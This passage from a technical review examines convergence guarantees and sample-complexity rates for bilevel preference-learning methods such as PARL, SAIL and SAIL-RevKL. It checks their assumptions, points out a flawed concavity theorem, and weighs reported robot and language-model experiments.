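| Almost 100% | −0.693 | Almost 0 | Best policy under the true reward |

A stationary point is where the slope is zero. The 70% and 7% policies are both stationary points, though the 7% policy has the lowest $J$. When gradient ascent starts anywhere below 7%, it moves towards never writing the better response, and the slope approaches zero along the way. A theorem that guarantees only a small gradient allows any of these outcomes.

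Convergence to a global optimum is a stronger claim, because it rules out every stationary point except the one at 70%.

Convergence to the best policy under the true reward is a still stronger guarantee. Here that policy, which maximises true reward minus the KL penalty, writes the better response almost every time. Yet $J$ is no higher for this policy than at the start of training, because the objective favours pairs with predictable labels, which this policy almost never produces. Proving convergence to the best policy would require showing both that training reaches the global optimum of $J$ and that this optimum is the best policy.

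### From a small gradient to a small gap

Sample complexity is the number of samples, such as labelled pairs, that an algorithm needs to bring its error below a target ε. Theorems usually give only its order in ε, leaving out constant factors and often logarithmic factors. At order ε⁻¹, halving ε takes twice as many samples, and at order ε⁻³ it takes eight times as many. The error may be a squared gradient norm, a gap in the objective or the square of that gap, so rates are comparable only if they measure error in the same way.

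A small gradient implies a small gap under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. For a loss $f$ of one variable with minimum $f^*$, it requires a constant $\mu>0$ such that, for every $x$,

$$\tfrac12 f'(x)^2\;\ge\;\mu\,\big(f(x)-f^*\big).$$

The loss $x^2$ satisfies this with $\mu=2$. So does $x^2+3\sin^2x$ with $\mu=0.17$, although it is not convex because it curves downwards around $x=\pi/2$. Where the slope of this second loss is 0.1, the loss is at most 0.03 above its minimum. The loss $x^4$ fails the condition because its slope shrinks too fast near zero. SAIL's objective in the example also fails it, because the slope at 7% is zero while $J$ is 0.04 below its maximum.

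Strong convexity implies the PL condition, but not the reverse. If the gradient also changes smoothly, gradient descent with a suitable step size removes at least a fixed fraction of the remaining gap at each step, so the number of steps grows only with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

### PARL's rate with exact derivatives

For A-PARL, Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient of the upper-level loss $F$ over $T$ reward updates satisfies

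$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\|\nabla F(\phi_t)\big\|^2\;\le\;\frac{C}{T}$$

for some constant $C$. Each update lowers the loss roughly in proportion to the squared gradient, and the loss can only fall so far, so the gradient cannot stay large. Making the typical gradient ten times smaller takes up to 100 times as many updates. This is convergence to a stationary point.

The proof assumes that the policy's objective satisfies the PL condition and has a single optimum for each reward model. It also assumes that no eigenvalue of the policy's Hessian comes within a fixed distance of zero, because the hypergradient contains its inverse. In the three-length example, the curvature is 0.071 at the stable point but only about 0.00004 after the collapse to one-sentence answers, so a bound that covered both would have a very large constant. An ordinary softmax policy violates the eigenvalue and single-optimum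 assumptions. Adding the same number to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the curvature in that direction is zero and the optimum isn't unique.

The abstract of *PARL* calls $O(1/T)$ a sample complexity, but $T$ counts reward updates, each of which uses exact gradients and Hessians. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that standard techniques could extend the analysis to sampled estimates. The number of policy steps per update also depends on the round, and the total error from incomplete policy training stays finite only if later rounds have more steps.

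### Rates for neural networks

Gaur, Bedi and colleagues (2024) object in *On the Global Convergence of Online RLHF with Neural Parametrization* that the closed form behind DPO and SAIL assumes a policy that can set each response's probability freely. They analyse a penalty method similar to PBRL, with neural networks for the reward model, policy and value function, and give a sample complexity of order $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$. The introduction also mentions $\varepsilon^{-3/2}$, but the theorem's batch sizes and step counts multiply to $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$.

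Here ε bounds the square of the gap to the best upper-level objective. The sample complexity scales as the gap to the power −7, so halving the gap takes 128 times as many samples.

The gap doesn't shrink to zero. Some error remains because the policy and value networks cannot represent everything exactly. Another term scales as $m^{-1/6}D^7$, where $D$ is the value network's depth and $m$ is its width. With two layers and a hidden constant of 1, that term would fall below 1 only at a width of more than four trillion.

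Gaur and colleagues get the global guarantee by assuming that the upper-level objective satisfies weak gradient domination, meaning that the optimality gap is at most a constant times the size of the gradient. This is weaker than the PL condition, which bounds the gap by the squared gradient, but it also rules out every stationary point that isn't a global optimum. Their theorem therefore describes how fast training reaches the optimum if there are no other stationary points.

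A second assumption, which is harder to accept, requires the distance between the policy's parameters and their optimum to be at most a constant times the gap between the policy's reward and the optimal reward. Near a smooth maximum inside the parameter space, this gap shrinks with the square of the distance. When the distance is ten times smaller, the gap is a hundred times smaller, so no constant satisfies the assumption all the way to the optimum.

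The upper-level objective, as printed, also uses the probability that the reward model assigns to each label instead of the log probability. With an apparent sign error corrected, this objective is optimised when the model is as confident as possible in whichever response labellers usually prefer. If 60% prefer A, a prediction of 100% scores better than the correct 60%, so even the global optimum would not recover the true reward.

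According to Wu and colleagues, *On the Sample Complexity Bounds in Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur et al., 2025) was the first sample-complexity analysis for general bilevel problems of this kind with a non-convex lower level, and its rate is of order $\varepsilon^{-3}$. The result mainly concerns local convergence, because it assumes neither convexity nor the PL condition at the upper level.

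### SAIL close to its starting point

Wu and colleagues list $\varepsilon^{-3}$ as the local rate for both PARL and SAIL, using the 2025 result as a benchmark. Their own appendix gives a better rate for SAIL. If the gradient changes smoothly and the sampled gradients are unbiased with bounded variance, SAIL reaches a mean squared gradient of ε with order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples. This holds for any differentiable policy, so it is the result that comes closest to applying to a fully trained language model. The argument is the one used for PARL, with a known limit on progress because $J$ starts at −0.69 and cannot exceed zero.

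A guarantee with a small ε can still be uninformative. With β = 0.1 and the bounded features described below, the squared gradient is at most 0.01 before training starts, so the untrained policy already satisfies a guarantee of ε = 0.01.

Proving global convergence is harder. The usual proofs in reinforcement learning compare two policies under the same reward, but in SAIL the reward changes with the policy. Wu and colleagues instead study the curvature of $J$ for a log-linear policy,

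$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\theta^\top\psi(x,y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\theta^\top\psi(x,y')}}.$$

Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a fixed feature vector of the prompt and the whole response, with norm at most 1, and training changes only the weights θ. The weights stay within a distance $B$ of their starting values. A further assumption is that moving θ in any direction changes the policy by at least some minimum amount.

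The first theorem states that $J$ is strongly concave, and so satisfies the PL condition, if $\beta B$ is below about 0.174. This region is small, because two feature vectors differ by at most 2. The score gap between two responses therefore stays below 0.35, and the policy's implicit reward never gives either response more than a 59% chance of being preferred.

The theorem is false as stated. The two-response example meets its assumptions, with a feature of 1 for the better response and 0 for the other. At the starting policy, which lies in the region for every $B$, the second derivative of $J$ is about +0.015, so $J$ is not concave there. The proof has the wrong sign on one term of the Hessian. With the sign corrected, the bound doesn't establish concavity at any radius.

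### Adding a reverse KL penalty

SAIL-RevKL, the variant Wu and colleagues propose, maximises

$$J_\gamma=J-\gamma R,\qquad R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

$R$ is the usual KL penalty with the two policies swapped, so it averages over the reference policy's responses. Up to a constant, it equals the supervised fine-tuning loss on responses sampled from the reference policy. For a log-linear policy, the second derivative of $R$ is the covariance of the features, which is positive semidefinite. A large enough γ therefore makes $J_\gamma$ strongly concave on the whole ball of radius $B$, even where $J$ is not.

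This second theorem still holds after the correction, but the proof now requires a larger penalty, with γ above $2(e^{2\beta B}+2\beta B)$, which is always more than 2. Wu and colleagues tested values from 0.001 to 0.1 in the experiment closest to their theory. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in the two-response example γ = 0.1 is just enough to restore concavity at the starting policy.

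A larger penalty also moves the optimum. In the example, the policy that maximises $J_\gamma$ writes the better response 70% of the time with no penalty, 66% with γ = 0.01, 41% with γ = 0.1 and 20.7% with γ = 2. At the strength that the corrected proof requires, the policy stays close to its starting point of 20%. Wu and colleagues bound the loss in $J$ due to the penalty. The bound is proportional to $(\gamma/\mu_\gamma)^2$, where $\mu_\gamma$ is the guaranteed curvature, so reducing γ does not make the bound small if the curvature disappears too.

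Under strong concavity, projected gradient ascent (which moves θ back to the edge of the ball whenever a step leaves it) brings the gap in $J_\gamma$ below ε with order $\varepsilon^{-1}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ samples. The number of steps grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and the batch size with $1/\varepsilon$. The theorem's printed bound shrinks only if the largest curvature is less than about 1.62 times the smallest, because the proof converts distances into gaps at every step, and each conversion loosens the bound by a factor. If the maximum lies inside the ball, converting only once, at the end, removes this restriction and gives the same rate. Wu and colleagues also assume a moderate limit on the curvature, because the limit they can derive is too large for a useful rate.

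The printed algorithm samples pairs from the current policy and then differentiates the loss on those pairs. Ordinary automatic differentiation would give the DPO term $T_2$ and the penalty but omit the sampling term $T_1$. The gradient would then be biased, contrary to the theorem's assumptions, and training would ignore the sampled pairs' dependence on the policy, which the bilevel formulation is meant to include. An implementation needs to add $T_1$ explicitly for the theorem to apply.

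### What a log-linear policy leaves out

Training a whole language model, or low-rank adapters inside it, changes the features along with the weights. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that training only the last layer comes closest to their theory.

Even then, a language model does not fully match a log-linear policy. A log-linear policy has one normalising sum per prompt, which cancels when the loss compares two responses and leaves a score gap that is linear in θ. A language model has a separate sum for each token that depends on the preceding words, so the sums for two different responses do not cancel. Some changes to the last layer also leave the policy unchanged, such as adding the same vector to every token's weights, and the theorem's assumptions exclude these.

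### Experiments with SAIL-RevKL

Wu and colleagues compared SAIL-RevKL with PEBBLE and plain SAIL on four robot tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. They report Cohen's $d$, the difference in mean reward divided by the standard deviation across runs. All the differences favour SAIL-RevKL. Against SAIL, $d$ was 0.87 for Walker Walk, 0.46 for Cheetah Run, 0.43 for Door Open and 0.09 for Walker Stand. Against PEBBLE, it ranged from 0.35 to 0.58. They say only that they used "multiple" seeds. With five per method, as in the PARL experiments, the standard error of $d$ would be about 0.6.

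In the language-model tests, GPT-4 compared each response with the dataset's preferred one. The table shows the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest are ties. The last three rows use γ = 0.1.

| Test | DPO | SAIL | SAIL-RevKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Qwen 0.5B | 26 / 60 | 29 / 71 | 43 / 51 |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen 0.5B | 0 / 93 | 1 / 91 | 3 / 79 |
| UltraFeedback, Phi-3 | 11 / 74 | 15 / 25 | 30 / 30 |
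| UltraFeedback, Llama-3 | 22 / 54 | 23 / 48 | 34 / 37 |
| Last layer only, Qwen 0.5B | 1 / 91 | 1 / 93 | 3 / 83 |
| Last layer only, Phi-3 | 13 / 37 | 16 / 40 | 23 / 43 |
| Last layer only, Llama-3 | 0 / 93 | 5 / 69 | 13 / 59 |

SAIL-RevKL won more often than SAIL in every row. Plain SAIL is the same method with γ = 0, so this comparison isolates the penalty better than SAIL's original experiments isolated the sampling term. The result for Phi-3 is less clear than its win rate suggests, because plain SAIL had fewer losses and a slightly better mean score relative to the dataset's responses (−0.15 against −0.30). All the percentages are whole numbers, which would fit a test set of 100 prompts. With 100 prompts, the difference between two win rates near 30% would have a standard error of about 6 points.

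The penalty may help mainly by limiting damage from training. In Ding and colleagues' tests on the same dataset, the untrained Phi-3 and Llama-3 already won about as often as SAIL-RevKL did in Wu and colleagues' tests. The two evaluations may differ in their prompts and treatment of ties, and Wu and colleagues' tables do not include the untrained models. The tables also do not include a stronger ordinary KL penalty, which might have the same effect. The experiments measure rewards and win rates rather than gradients, curvature or the gap in $J_\gamma$, so they do not test the theorems.

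### The results compared

"Samples" in the table means order of sample complexity, and the last column shows whether the theorem's conclusion says anything about the true reward.

| Objective and source | Main assumptions | Convergence to | Rate | True reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARL, Chakraborty and colleagues | Unique policy optimum, PL at the lower level, curvature bounded away from zero, exact gradients and Hessians | Stationary point | Mean squared gradient $O(1/T)$ in reward updates | No |
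| Bilevel RLHF with neural networks, Gaur and colleagues, 2024 | Weak gradient domination at the upper level, distance to the policy optimum bounded by lost reward | Global optimum, up to approximation error | $\varepsilon^{-7/2}$ samples for a squared gap of ε | No |
| General bilevel reinforcement learning, Gaur and co-authors, 2025 | Non-convex lower level, no PL at the upper level | Local convergence | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ samples | No |
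| SAIL, Wu and colleagues | Smooth objective, unbiased gradients with bounded variance | Stationary point | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples for a mean squared gradient of ε | No |
| SAIL for $\beta B<0.174$, Wu and colleagues | Log-linear policy, every direction of θ changes the policy | Strong concavity near the start (false as stated) | None | No |
| SAIL-RevKL, Wu and colleagues | As in the two rows above, plus a large enough γ | Global optimum of $J_\gamma$ within the ball | $\varepsilon^{-1}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ samples for a gap of ε | No |
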